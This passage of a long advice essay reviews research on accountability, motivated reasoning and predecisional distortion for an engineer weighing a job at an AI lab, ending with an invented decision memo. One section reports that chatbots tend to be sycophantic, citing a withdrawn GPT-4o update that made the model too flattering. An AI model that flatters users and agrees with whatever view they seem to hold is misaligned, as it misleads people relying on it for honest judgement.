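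Nobody marked the essays independently, so the lower grades were not necessarily more accurate. The students may also have toned down what they said without changing what they believed, and Sedikides and colleagues acknowledge that they could not use their measure to distinguish this from a change in belief.

In 2013, Pitesa and Thau reported three studies of people investing other people's money. This is closer to the engineer's position, since participants could profit from their choice while someone else bore the losses. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* (Self, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) summarises the results. Participants who expected to explain to the experimenter how they had reached their decision made fewer risky investments that were likely to enrich themselves and lose the owner's money. Those who expected to explain the outcome they foresaw made more of these investments.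 Pitesa and Thau concluded that process accountability worked by making people feel they had less power to do as they liked.

Self and colleagues describe a similar contrast in a hiring experiment that Brtek and Motowidlo published in 2002. Participants watched 30 taped job interviews and rated the candidates' answers. Those who expected to justify their procedure gave ratings that corresponded better to supervisors' assessments of the candidates' job performance. Those who expected their ratings to be compared with experts' did worse. But Lu and colleagues tried both process and outcome accountability in Study 5, and neither reduced the self-interest bias. So the distinction between process and outcome can't explain the conflicting results by itself.

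### What could reconcile the results

Anonymity probably explains some of the conflict between the findings. The anonymous students who justified their grades in writing were in nearly the same position as the accountable participants in Lu and colleagues' second study, and neither group differed reliably from people who did not have to justify anything. Anonymity explains the third and fifth studies less convincingly, because participants in those studies expected to speak to an experimenter and said so when asked.

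How the self-serving answer would look to the listener may also matter. A student who gives top marks to a mediocre essay risks embarrassment in front of an expert. An investor who gambled with someone else's savings for his own profit would find that awkward to explain. But a participant who calls the decider trustworthy can say that the decider seemed reasonable, and the interviewer is unlikely to think her greedy. Accountability may therefore restrain self-interest mainly when the self-serving answer is hard to defend. None of these experiments directly varied how hard the answer was to defend, so this is a guess, but it fits the results reasonably well.

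This would be a problem for the engineer, because she can explain the job entirely in terms of safety research, and a reader who never hears about the salary has no reason to ask whether it influenced her. If she also wrote about the pay and her friends at the lab, she would have something uncomfortable to explain, as the investors did.

Accountability may also help less when an error comes from self-interest rather than lack of effort. Early notice helped Tetlock's participants partly because it made them think harder, which can correct careless mistakes. Exley and Kessler (2019), in *Motivated Errors*, ran experiments with more than 4,200 people and found that selfish motives produce systematic mistakes of the kind that researchers usually blame on limited reasoning ability. The mistakes disappeared, or became much rarer, without the selfish motive. An engineer who overlooks the main objection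 to joining may look careless when she actually had a motive to miss it. Thinking harder may then give her more reasons for the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues cite research in which people thought more about issues that affected them personally but still reasoned in their own favour.

Committing to a standard in advance does not always help either. *Mis-Nudging Morality* reports experiments in which participants did some work and could then take more pay than they should. Asking them beforehand what wage would be fair did not prevent self-serving behaviour, though a more realistic way of asking reduced the problem. Similarly, the engineer might write in January that she would join only a lab with strong safety commitments, then in March interpret "strong" loosely enough to include the lab that offers her a job.

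### Regulators, managers and the student laboratory

Most of the evidence for accountability comes from students answering questions that had no consequences for them. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019) reviews 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. About 83% of this research was done in laboratories, and about 73% used student samples. Aleksovska and colleagues found many desirable effects on how people decide and behave, but warned that the findings do not always transfer to public administration.

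A review of this kind can also make a method look more dependable than it is. According to Aleksovska's supplement, the search covered published articles, published books and conference papers, so if researchers who found no effect tended not to release their results, the review would have missed them. Lu and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analyses beforehand and published the results even where the hypotheses failed, so their findings deserve more weight than three more entries on a list of 266.

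In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, Schillemans and colleagues tested whether accountability also helps professionals. They adapted Tetlock's 1983 experiment on first impressions to a regulatory case with conflicting and incomplete information and gave it to working regulators as well as students. Accountable regulators spent longer on the case and recalled its facts more accurately. They also avoided giving too much weight to whatever they read last (recency bias).

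This is encouraging because regulators judge cases for a living, so accountability might have helped them little. They judged more accurately than the students but still made avoidable errors, which accountability reduced. However, the case was artificial, and the regulators had nothing to gain from either decision.

*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (*Psychological Science*, July 2026) reports the largest test of accountability in a real workplace, a preregistered experiment at one company in which 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees. The researchers found no evidence that an accountability intervention narrowed the gap between the ratings of white and racial-minority employees. They think that too small a sample or inattentive managers are unlikely explanations. Similar wording did change people's decisions in a separate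 online experiment.

That contrast makes it harder to apply laboratory findings to a career. People may respond to an instruction about accountability when the case is hypothetical and they have little other information. A manager rating people she works with already has to face them and her own boss afterwards, so one more request to justify herself may not change much. Self and colleagues cite several studies in which raters inflated their ratings when they had to answer to the people they were rating.

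The field experiment did not measure self-interest bias, and its managers were following their employer's instruction, whereas an engineer who writes a memo decides to do so herself. She may take the exercise more seriously because she chose it, but with no employer checking, she can also drop the memo, soften it or pick another reader as soon as it becomes uncomfortable.

### When irrelevant details count

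Accountability also makes judgment worse in some tasks. The best-documented example is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information on a judgment.

Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, described himself as cheerful, and had never dated anyone for more than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these extra facts worthless for predicting grades. The researchers told participants to predict an average of about 3.0 if they felt they had nothing useful to go on.

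When people saw only study hours, their predictions were 0.58 points away from that average if they did not expect to explain themselves, and 0.62 points away if they did. Adding irrelevant details reduced these distances to 0.32 and 0.11, a drop of a little under half for the first group and more than four-fifths for the accountable group. For a Robert who studies 31 hours a week, the accountable group's prediction would fall from roughly 3.6 to 3.1, which is close to average.

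A second task produced the same pattern. Participants estimated how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11 with 6 as average. Irrelevant facts, such as a skiing injury and a liking for jokes, moved estimates closer to average, from 2.35 points away to 1.45 among unaccountable participants and from 2.55 to 0.45 among accountable ones.

Accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the others when Tetlock and Boettger gave them further relevant evidence that pointed the same way, so they were not simply being cautious. They used all the information they had but became no better at telling which of it was useful. One participant thought Robert's short relationships suggested emotional instability, and therefore poor grades. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality.

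Their thoughts about the diluted cases also scored higher on integrative complexity (2.10 against 1.50 for Robert). In the timing experiment, no group scored higher than about 2. Here a similar score went with worse predictions, so a memo can show signs of careful thought and still give too much weight to trivia.

Tetlock and Boettger themselves raise a good objection. People don't usually mention irrelevant facts in ordinary conversation, so participants could reasonably assume that the experimenter had mentioned tennis for a reason. Those who expected an interview may have thought he wanted them to use it. If so, they were trying to cooperate with him, and might be able to ignore irrelevant facts in everyday life.

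The objection helps the engineer less than it seems to. Much of what she knows about the lab comes from its recruiters and from friends who work there, and she will naturally assume that what they choose to tell her is relevant. She may hear that the founders answer questions at lunch, that the team hikes together and that a famous researcher has just joined. She learns little from this about whether her work would speed up a technology she fears. If she is writing for a thoughtful reader, she may still work all of it into her reasons unless she first asks whether each fact could change her answer.

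### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Having to give reasons can also push people towards options that are easy to justify. Suppose the engineer can't decide between an offer from one lab and her present job. A second lab with a weaker safety record then offers her the same work for less money. She has no reason to take the second offer, and it has no bearing on whether the first lab is better than her present job. But she can now write that the first lab is plainly better than the second, which sounds like a reason to join it. Researchers call this the attraction effect, or the decoy effect.

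The compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes, is similar. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Itamar Simonson argued that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they have the best reasons for, and that an option gives them a reason to choose it by being in the middle or by clearly beating another option. In his experiments on consumer choices, both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others.

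In *Regret Salience and Accountability in the Decoy Effect* (2013), Connolly, Reb and Kausel again found that accountability to others did not reduce the decoy effect and might strengthen it. Prompting people to think about whether they would regret their choice removed the effect. They proposed that a thin justification may satisfy an outside audience, while people who imagine regretting a choice hold themselves to a higher standard.

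For people worried about AI, a job on a lab's safety team is an obvious compromise between building the lab's products and refusing to work there. The engineer can tell her alarmed friends that she isn't making the models more powerful, and tell her friends at the lab that she is joining them. The job may also be the best thing she could do. But if not knowing how her reader will react makes her want a position that nobody will attack very hard, she may choose the safety team for that reason and never examine what the team does.

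### When analysing reasons spoils a preference

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found that analysing one's reasons can itself make judgment worse. They had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of .55. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was .11.

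Agreement with experts is a questionable test of whether someone likes a jam. A later study by Wilson and colleagues, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), instead asked students how satisfied they were with a poster they had picked to take home a few weeks earlier. Those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied.

Wilson thinks this happens because people often don't know why they like something. When they have to give reasons, they mention whatever comes to mind and is easy to put into words, then shift their preference to match. It may be easier to explain why a poster is funny than why a painting is pleasant to live with.

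The usual reply is that jams and posters are matters of taste, where a person's immediate reaction is good evidence and argument adds little. The engineer, by contrast, can't use her feelings to find out whether a lab's research makes a catastrophe more likely, and the salary may have influenced any feelings she hasn't examined.

The reply is a good one for that part of her decision. But she also has to judge whether she would get on with her manager, enjoy the work and be happy in another city. Here, a vague reluctance after a day with the team may be a better guide than a paragraph of reasons. She may leave it out of the memo because she can't defend it, then persuade herself that it didn't matter. Wilson and colleagues also found that explaining an attitude is more likely to change it when the person knows little about the subject. By that standard, writing out her reasons is unlikely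 to change her opinions about AI risk, which she has argued over for years, but more likely to change her impressions of life at the lab.

### From the experiments to a job offer

None of these researchers studied people deciding whether to take a job, so any advice to the engineer combines findings from different tasks. The best-supported advice rests on a modest benefit: she will probably notice more considerations if she expects questions from a reader she can't predict than she would alone. The study of regulators suggests that this kind of benefit extends beyond students.

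The evidence that a reader will also counteract her wish for the money is much weaker, especially if she writes her reasons anonymously. The essay experiments provide some evidence that a named reader who will question her could help, but the students in them were judging a page they had just written, for an audience that could embarrass them. Applying those results to a decision about where to work for several years is an extrapolation.

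The size of the engineer's stake also makes extrapolation harder. Participants in the tongue-twister game could gain 50p from an unfair decision, while she might multiply her income. A larger reward could strengthen the bias or make her more suspicious of herself, and these experiments don't show which. The biases that Lu and colleagues measured were fairly small, between 0.14 and 0.39 standard deviations, so they could change a close judgement but would seldom reverse a clear one.

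Accountability could also make an engineer too self-critical. Expecting a judgemental reader made students dwell on their weaknesses and mark themselves down, whether or not their essays deserved it. An engineer who expects a severe reader might likewise judge her case for joining too harshly, and turn down a job she ought to take because accepting it would look greedy.

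## Choosing when to write and who will read it

In the 1989 experiment, people committed to a position at a clear moment, when they marked a scale. The engineer will spend weeks or months in a hiring process, committing herself gradually and to different people. She may have made up her mind long before she receives a contract, so the advice to write before deciding is only useful if she can tell when she is making the decision.

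### What she has committed at each stage

Employers differ in how they hire, but a typical process for a professional job looks something like this.

| Stage | What she has committed | To whom | What withdrawing would cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First contact | An hour of conversation | A recruiter, or a friend at the lab | Nothing |
| Application | A written account of why she wants the job | The lab | Almost nothing |
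| Interviews | The same account given aloud, and days of preparation | People who may become her colleagues | Wasted effort and some embarrassment |
| Offer | Nothing new | Nobody | A polite refusal |
| Verbal yes | Her word | The hiring manager, and usually her family and friends | A broken promise |
| Signature | A contract | The lab as her employer | Whatever the contract and local law say, and some goodwill |
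| Resignation | Her present job and income | Her present employer | Possibly a job she can't get back |

When the offer arrives, only the lab has made a promise. The candidate also knows more than before about the role, the pay and the people.

By then, however, she has been arguing for the job since she applied. Interviewers ask candidates why they want to work at the lab, and few candidates admit to doubts about joining. She may have argued for joining half a dozen times, to people whose view she knew, and never argued against it. Her own answers may persuade her, much as the prospect of arguing a case persuaded O'Brien's participants.

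She can also commit herself outside the hiring process by telling friends that she is "probably going", no longer answering other recruiters, or looking at flats near the office. None of this binds her, but it gives her something to explain if she changes her mind.

### Deciding before the signature

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave 80 students a choice between two imaginary jobs. Before seeing the offers, the students rated features a job might have, such as a long commute or a private office. They then read offers from two department store chains. Splendor offered a private office and a short commute, and Bonnie's Best offered higher pay and more holiday. The researchers told the students to wait to decide, because another company might buy one of the chains and cancel its new jobs. While they waited, the students rated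 the same features again and then said which job they were leaning toward. Finally, they learned that the purchase would not happen and chose a job.

The researchers combined the ratings into a score from −1 to 1, where lower numbers favour Bonnie's Best. Students who later chose Bonnie's Best averaged −0.07 at first, −0.22 while waiting, and −0.27 after choosing, so about three-quarters of the change came before they chose. Students who chose Splendor showed no reliable change while waiting, which makes the result less consistent than summaries suggest. Only four of the 80 chose against their earlier leaning.

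In another experiment with the same two chains, the researchers placed one in a fun part of town with good shops and restaurants, which swayed most students' choices. Students also came to rate the other features of the job they chose more favourably than before, although the location didn't change those features, such as the size of a cubicle. If the engineer likes the lab because her friends work there, she may likewise start to find its safety plans more convincing.

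Psychologists use the term "predecisional distortion" for people's tendency to judge new information in favour of whichever option they currently prefer. J. Edward Russo and colleagues study it by presenting two options one feature at a time and asking people, after each feature, which option they prefer so far. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews the research. In one set of experiments, people judged that "tasteful, newly renovated interiors" favoured the apartment they preferred, even though both apartments had them. Changing the order in which people learn the same facts typically changes the share choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points. Paying people to be accurate does not remove the distortion.

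People may distort information more before a choice than after it. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found more distortion from both existing and developing preferences than after a decision. *Predecisional distortion of product information*, a later report on two experiments with consumer products, found roughly twice as much distortion before a decision as after it. The distortion before a decision appeared even when people did not have to choose, because they privately formed a preference anyway.

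*Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* includes an experiment on risky choices, with 223 participants, that tested whether repeatedly asking people which option is ahead creates the leader that then biases them. Dropping the repeated questions did not significantly change people's final choices.

Someone in this state can research both sides and still judge the evidence with a bias. In the three studies in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, people who had not yet chosen did not favour information that supported their preference when deciding what to look at, and they said they had aimed for a balance of positive and negative information. But they judged what they found in favour of the option they preferred. The engineer could read five essays for joining a lab and five against, and conclude that the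 five against were poorly argued.

Swider (2012), in *Applicant Attitudes across the Recruitment Process*, surveyed 178 undergraduates eight times during a five-month internship application season. The students viewed firms whose offers they would later accept differently from firms they would turn down. Their views of the firms' image differed from the start, and their views of how well they would fit in began to differ after a little over three weeks.

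A student can like a firm in the first week and be right, so choosing an early favourite isn't proof of bias. But *Trying to choose which job you should take?* (Alsup, 2022) reports that two later studies by Swider and a colleague found that applicants' initial preferences also influenced how they interpreted information about their offers. Swider told Alsup that recruiters should therefore try to become a candidate's favourite as early as possible. A friendly lunch at a lab in the spring may influence the engineer's decision more than anything she reads in the autumn.

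Expecting to answer to someone may not stop this distortion. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000) tested 90 auditors from one accounting firm and 76 salespeople from a drug company. The participants made a professional decision, chose a restaurant for a business dinner and chose between two dry cleaners. Both groups distorted information substantially, almost as much in the professional decisions as in the others. Accountability resembling a supervisor's review reduced the distortion somewhat among the salespeople and not at all among the auditors.

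The auditors distorted less than the salespeople to begin with, and seemed to behave as if someone were always going to check their work. People who become auditors probably differ from people who go into sales in other ways, so years of checking may not explain this. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000), a press release from the journal's publisher, includes the researchers' warning that a supervisor may not detect the distortion either, because she doesn't know everything her subordinate knows. The engineer's reader will have the same difficulty, because he can question what she wrote about her future team but didn't meet them himself.

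### Justifying the choice afterwards

Cognitive dissonance theory is the older explanation of self-justification, and it places self-justification after the decision. In this theory, people feel discomfort when what they have done conflicts with something they believe, and they can relieve it by changing the belief. Leon Festinger, who developed the theory, thought this process required commitment. If he was right, the engineer need not worry much about dissonance until she gives her word or signs.

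A classic test of the theory asks students to write an essay against their own opinion, for instance in favour of higher tuition fees. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will experience more dissonance than students with little choice, and so will change their opinion more (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024, *When Replication Fails*). When 39 laboratories in 19 countries repeated the experiment with 4,898 participants, freedom to refuse made no significant difference. However, students who wrote in favour of higher fees changed their opinions more than students who wrote a neutral essay.

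The researchers drew mixed conclusions in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Vaidis said the results cast doubt on this kind of experiment as robust evidence for cognitive dissonance theory, while Sleegers thought the difference from the neutral essay tended to support the theory's core hypothesis.

The replication is only indirect evidence about someone who has just picked a job, because its students were not choosing between two options. It also does not undermine the 1989 results on writing late, which Tetlock does not attribute to dissonance. The difference that the replication did find is probably more relevant to the engineer, because a cover letter is a one-sided essay. Students who wrote a one-sided essay changed their opinions whether or not they had felt free to refuse.

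### When to write

If preferences start to affect judgement this early, a memo written the night before she signs is better than one written the week after, but it may still be too late to be impartial, so she would do better to write twice.

Before she applies, or at the latest before the first interview, she should note what would count for and against joining a lab and how much each matters to her. She should finish the decision memo once she knows the terms of the offer, but before she says yes to anyone. If the lab wants an answer within a few days, she can ask for another week.

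The best evidence for the early note is an experiment that DeKay describes, in which distortion disappeared when people first considered detailed descriptions of the features that the options could have. They had decided how much they liked each feature before they had a leading option to favour. This is one successful study. The engineer may still stretch a word such as "strong" to fit the lab that offers her a job, but she will be able to see that she has done so by rereading her note.

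She can't rely on memory for that. *Positive Illusions* (2005) describes two studies, each a year long, of graduating students looking for full-time work. The students thought their preferences had been more consistent than they were. Those with this illusion felt better during the search, were more satisfied with the outcome and received more job offers, so they had little reason to notice it. An engineer who cared most about research freedom in January and about pay in June may sincerely remember caring most about pay all along.

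The engineer should also find her readers when she writes the early note, months before she has a memo to show them. As in Tetlock and Kim's personality study, she needs to know before she sees the evidence that she will have to explain her judgment. If she knows before her interviews that somebody will ask what she learned about the lab's safety work, she is more likely to ask about it.

### If she has already said yes

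Someone who reads this advice a week after accepting an offer is too late to write an early memo, but she may already have a partial record of her thinking. Messages she sent to friends before the interviews, or a list of worries in an old notebook, are better evidence of what she thought then than anything she could reconstruct now.

She can also check how committed she is. After a verbal yes, she can still withdraw with one unpleasant phone call. If she can name something that would make her withdraw, the decision is still partly open and a memo may affect it. Otherwise, whatever she writes will justify a choice she has already made, and she should date it and note that she had already decided.

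Waiting may help a little. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, used the choice between the two department stores again to test how long the changes in people's ratings last. Among 28 students, ratings of each feature's desirability had returned to about their original level a week after the choice. Among 82 other students, this happened within 15 minutes. So the engineer might rate the considerations again after a week, without looking at her earlier answers, and compare the two sets of ratings.

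Before collecting the last ratings, however, the researchers told the students that both chains had been taken over and had moved out of state. The students no longer had a job to feel good about, so they had no reason to keep favouring it. The result may not apply to the engineer, because she will still have her job and people will keep asking her about it. Even in the experiment, the students had not clearly gone back to giving their chosen job's drawbacks as much weight as before.

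### The readers she would think of first

Most of the people the engineer would naturally ask to read her memo have views she could write down in advance.

Recruiters want to fill the position. Her future colleagues chose to join, so a strong argument against joining is also an argument against their choice. The same is true of friends at the lab, who also want her company. Their views on AI may be harder to predict, since many lab employees are openly worried about it, but a friend who fears the next model can still think she should come and help. Critics of the labs are just as predictably against her joining. Even if she can't predict her partner's views on AI, she may easily predict how her partner feels about moving to San Francisco.

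Any of these people may know useful things, and she should talk to them. But as readers of the memo, they would invite conformity.

Knowing a superior's view may also change how people read evidence. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, notes that auditors now learn their supervisors' views earlier than they used to. He tested experimentally whether auditors then agree with those views because they distort the evidence before deciding. If the hiring manager tells the engineer that outside critics don't understand the technology, she may read those critics differently afterward.

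She may also adapt the kind of reasons she gives. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Staff in research and client accounts, whose supervisors tend to favour numbers, relied more on the data when they expected to be accountable for their predictions. Creative staff, whose supervisors tend to favour empathy and personal judgement, relied on it less. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate.

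These people leaned towards a way of deciding that their own department respected, though nobody had told them which advertisements to like. If the engineer writes for readers who like probability estimates, she may calculate how much her work would reduce the chance of disaster and leave out that she would be ashamed to build the product. If she writes for readers who talk mainly about moral responsibility, she may do the reverse. Even readers whose conclusions she can't guess could push her in one direction if they all reason in the same style.

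She could get round this by answering to both sides at once, for instance to a friend at the lab and a friend who thinks nobody should work there. Chang and colleagues, whose forecasting study appears below, cite Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) as evidence that mixed forms of accountability can lead to complex, flexible thinking. But she knows both friends' views, so she could aim for a text that neither will attack, perhaps by writing one paragraph for each and never saying which consideration matters more. Or she might put off the decision, the paralysis Tetlock warned of when people have too many audiences.

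### Questions about method or results

Her readers can judge her on how she reached her decision or on how it turns out. In experiments, judging people on their process has usually worked better. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people who had to justify their process gave probability judgements that better matched how often they were right. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) gives two explanations that psychologists have offered for this. People judged on outcomes may become too anxious to think flexibly, and a demand for good results, which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, doesn't tell anyone how to get them.

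Patil and colleagues also found weaknesses in this evidence. In most of the experiments, people who had to justify their process did not know what the evaluator counted as a good process, so they had to look for a method almost anyone would accept. People who answered for outcomes often knew the standard in advance. The benefit may therefore have come partly from uncertainty about the audience. In an organisation where everybody knows the approved procedure, people can satisfy process accountability by following it, even when it is bad.

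This could easily happen to the engineer. If she spends time with people who argue about AI risk, she probably knows which habits they take as signs of careful thought, such as stating probabilities and presenting the other side's best case. If a reader tells her beforehand exactly what he will look for, she can more easily adopt those habits for show.

Patil and colleagues think that tone may also explain some of the results. Researchers usually invited the process groups to an interview about how they had reached their judgements, which may have made participants feel that their thinking was valued. The outcome groups sometimes got only a bonus for being right. A request to "help us to understand why you see things as you do" may affect people differently from a demand that they defend their views. The engineer's reader should be curious and persistent, but not accusatory.

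The strongest evidence for holding people accountable for outcomes comes from forecasting. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 people for ten months as they answered up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Some people were accountable only for their accuracy, some only for the quality of their reasoning, and some for both equally.

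The researchers scored accuracy with the Brier score, which penalises forecasts according to how far they were from what happened. For a question with two possible answers, if *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave to the answer that proved right, the score is

Brier score = (1 − *p*)² + (0 − (1 − *p*))² = 2(1 − *p*)²

A forecaster who gave 75% to the right answer scores 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast scores 0.5, and a forecast of 100% on the wrong answer scores 2.

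Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages, with lower scores being better. The group accountable for outcomes scored 0.28, the group accountable for process scored 0.33, and the group accountable for both scored 0.30. The gap between the outcome and process groups was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Forecasters with no accountability did worse, at 0.41, but the researchers caution that these people were not well matched with the others.

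Half of the process score came from easily counted things, including how many links people put in their explanations and how often they clicked on news stories. The other half came from fellow forecasters' ratings of the explanations. A better measure of good reasoning might have produced better forecasts. Still, the process group had received forecasting training and monthly feedback, far more than the engineer's readers will give her.

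Process accountability had one clear advantage. People who had to answer for their reasoning wrote explanations that did more to help readers revise their own forecasts and become more accurate. Someone reading the engineer's memo needs that kind of explanation to find its weak points.

The forecasters under outcome accountability learned about three times a month whether they had been right. The engineer can get that kind of feedback only on smaller matters. She might write that she has an 80% chance of still being on the safety team after a year, and agree that a reader will ask her about it then. For everything else, her readers will have to ask how she reached her conclusions, which may also curb self-interest, as it did in Pitesa and Thau's experiments.

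### Finding readers and using them

No experiment has tested a complete arrangement of this kind for job offers. The following procedure combines the conditions that helped in different experiments.

1. She chooses two or three people who know the field and whose good opinion matters to her. None of them should gain or lose much by her decision. They should know who she is, because in the essay experiments anonymous justification did little.
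2. She avoids choosing only people who think alike. Tetlock and Mellers note a worry that peer reviewers miss errors in drafts when they are too similar in outlook. At least one reader should be someone whose view on whether she should join she can't predict.
3. She asks the readers not to tell her what they think of joining, and doesn't tell them which way she is leaning. The memo she sends gives both cases. She writes down her own conclusion separately and keeps it until they have asked their questions.
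4. She tells them about the pay, the friends at the lab and anything else that might be influencing her, so that they can ask about it.
5. They meet or talk before she answers the lab. The readers ask how she worked. They might ask which facts she got only from people at the lab, what she read that made her less sure, what she left out because it was hard to defend, and whether she would have accepted the same argument for a job she didn't want.

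The second step may be difficult because the field is small and many people in it have published their views on the labs. She can ask a trusted colleague to find a suitable reader and not tell her who it is until she has finished the memo. If that is impractical, readers who are known to disagree are an acceptable substitute, although there is less evidence for using them.

She has two reasons to keep her leaning to herself. A friend who knows she wants the job may go easy on her out of kindness, and she may start to defend a leaning once she has announced it. Her readers will sometimes guess it, but not telling them is probably still enough to keep the conversation on her reasoning.

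Before she has decided, she should avoid asking her readers whether to take the job. Their role is to make her answer for her reasoning, which they can do without having an opinion about her career. If they give advice, she learns their views and can conform to them. She can also pick the adviser she agrees with, or let a confident one decide for her. If she wants advice, and she may well need it, she can get it from other people.

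### Whether a chatbot can be a reader

The engineer could paste her memo into a chatbot at any hour and ask for objections without word getting around. Chatbots can discuss AI in detail, and she would probably get several good objections in under a minute.

But she may not be accountable to a machine in the relevant sense. The experiments described so far used human audiences, real or invented, so they don't show whether people prepare more carefully when they expect a machine to question them. She may not, because she can close the window when a question becomes uncomfortable, delete the conversation, or reword the memo until she gets a kinder answer. The machine may restrain her no more than the relaxed reader restrained students in the essay experiments.

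Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. Newer models may be better, but the engineer can't assume that hers is free of the problem. If the memo shows which way she is leaning, a sycophantic chatbot is an extreme case of a known audience, because it will agree with whatever view she seems to hold.

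The chatbot may also come from the lab she is considering joining, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell one. She would not choose an employee of the lab as her reader, and although the chatbot's answers don't necessarily favour the lab, she has no easy way to check.

She can still use a chatbot to prepare for her human readers. She could write two versions of the memo, one leaning towards joining and one against, and submit them in separate conversations. If the chatbot praises her judgement in both, she should ignore the praise. The objections may still be worth reading, and she can take any she can't answer to someone who will remember next month that she couldn't answer them.

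## Writing the decision memo, with a worked example

In *How to make tough career decisions*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, warns that the usual list of pros and cons makes it easy to give an unimportant factor too much weight. It offers a nine-step process instead. The job-seeker defines the decision, writes out four to seven priorities, looks for more options and ranks them. She then lists the uncertainties most likely to change the ranking, investigates those and ranks the options again. Finally she makes her best guess, prepares a backup plan and acts.

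Most of this also applies to a decision memo. But 80,000 Hours treats justifying one's reasoning to someone else as an extra technique for people who want to reduce bias further, while a decision memo is written for its readers. It has to give them enough information to question the writer properly, including some things she would rather leave out.

### The evidence for writing decisions down

No known trial has tested decision memos for jobs at AI labs. The case for writing one rests on the accountability experiments and on scattered evidence about writing when making other decisions.

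*A checklist for making rational career decisions*, by 80,000 Hours, refers to evidence that people decide better when they write out their main criteria and assess each option against them. Its example is job interviews, where an employer compares many candidates for similar posts. Someone with two offers gets much less practice at comparing options, but writing down her criteria may still help her notice if she changes them halfway through.

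Research on career counselling is a little closer. Career Vision, a careers organisation, describes an analysis of 62 career programmes by Brown and Ryan Krane. Of the 18 programme components compared, five contributed significantly to how well the programmes worked. They included workbooks or written exercises, and individual interpretation and feedback. That is encouraging for a memo that somebody reads and questions. But programmes with written exercises may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the writing itself may not be why they worked better.

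Studies disagree about whether analysing the reasons for a choice makes people more satisfied with it. In Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less happy with it. Kmett and colleagues (1999), in *The influence of decision aids on high school students' satisfaction with their college choice decision*, point out that several other researchers found the reverse, with people more satisfied when they had used a decision aid that made them consider their reasons. Satisfaction is a poor test of a decision memo in any case, because someone who has talked herself into a job may still be satisfied with it.

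A written record helps people check their memory of a decision. In *Keeping a decision journal*, the Alliance for Decision Education quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who says that people remember how they made a decision in a way that favours themselves. He recommends writing down beforehand what one expects to happen and why. The published material on decision journals seems to consist of templates and advice like this, without trials of whether people who keep a journal make better decisions.

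### An invented case

In this invented example, Ruth is a safety researcher whose university contract is about to end. She has two job offers. One is from an AI lab, where she would join a team that looks for signs of deception in the lab's models. The other is from a nonprofit that tests several labs' models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results.

Her memo begins with the exact choice and the alternatives she would really consider. "Should I work at an AI lab?" is too broad for anyone to help her with. She writes instead:

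> By 14 March I have to choose between the research job on the lab's deception team and the testing job at the nonprofit. I could also turn both down and stay at the university until September, when my funding runs out.

80,000 Hours thinks considering too few options is one of the most important mistakes in career decisions, so she should look for more before she writes the memo. But she should leave out any she would never take. A third offer, from a careless start-up, would only be a decoy that made the lab look good by comparison.

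Ruth next lists the facts she relies on, each with its source. She has read two papers that the team published last year. She knows from the offer letter that she would be on that team. Her future manager told her that the lab delays a release when the team finds a serious problem, but he gave no example. She has not seen the contract's terms on publishing research.

Listing the sources shows a reader that one of Ruth's most important facts comes only from the man who wants to hire her, though he may well be honest. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours expects that most managers and employees who praise the work are sincere, but notes that they are at the company partly because they believe in its decisions. It recommends looking for costly evidence of a company's intentions, such as large expenditures. It has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for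 risk-reducing roles to try out for different ones, so the team named in Ruth's offer letter is worth checking.

She then lists her reasons, with a weight for each.

| Consideration | Favours | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to models months before their release | Lab | Large |
| Her findings could change how the lab trains its next model | Lab | Large |
| A manager who has supervised this kind of research for years | Lab | Medium |
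| More computing power for experiments | Lab | Medium |
| About three times the pay (personal) | Lab | Large |
| Two close friends work there (personal) | Lab | Medium |
| Better safety methods make models easier to sell, which could speed up development | Nonprofit | Large |
| The lab may stop her publishing what she finds | Nonprofit | Large |
| The lab is 20 minutes further from home | Nonprofit | Small |
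| She would need several months to learn the lab's software | Nonprofit | Small |
| Both jobs would start in May | Neither | None |
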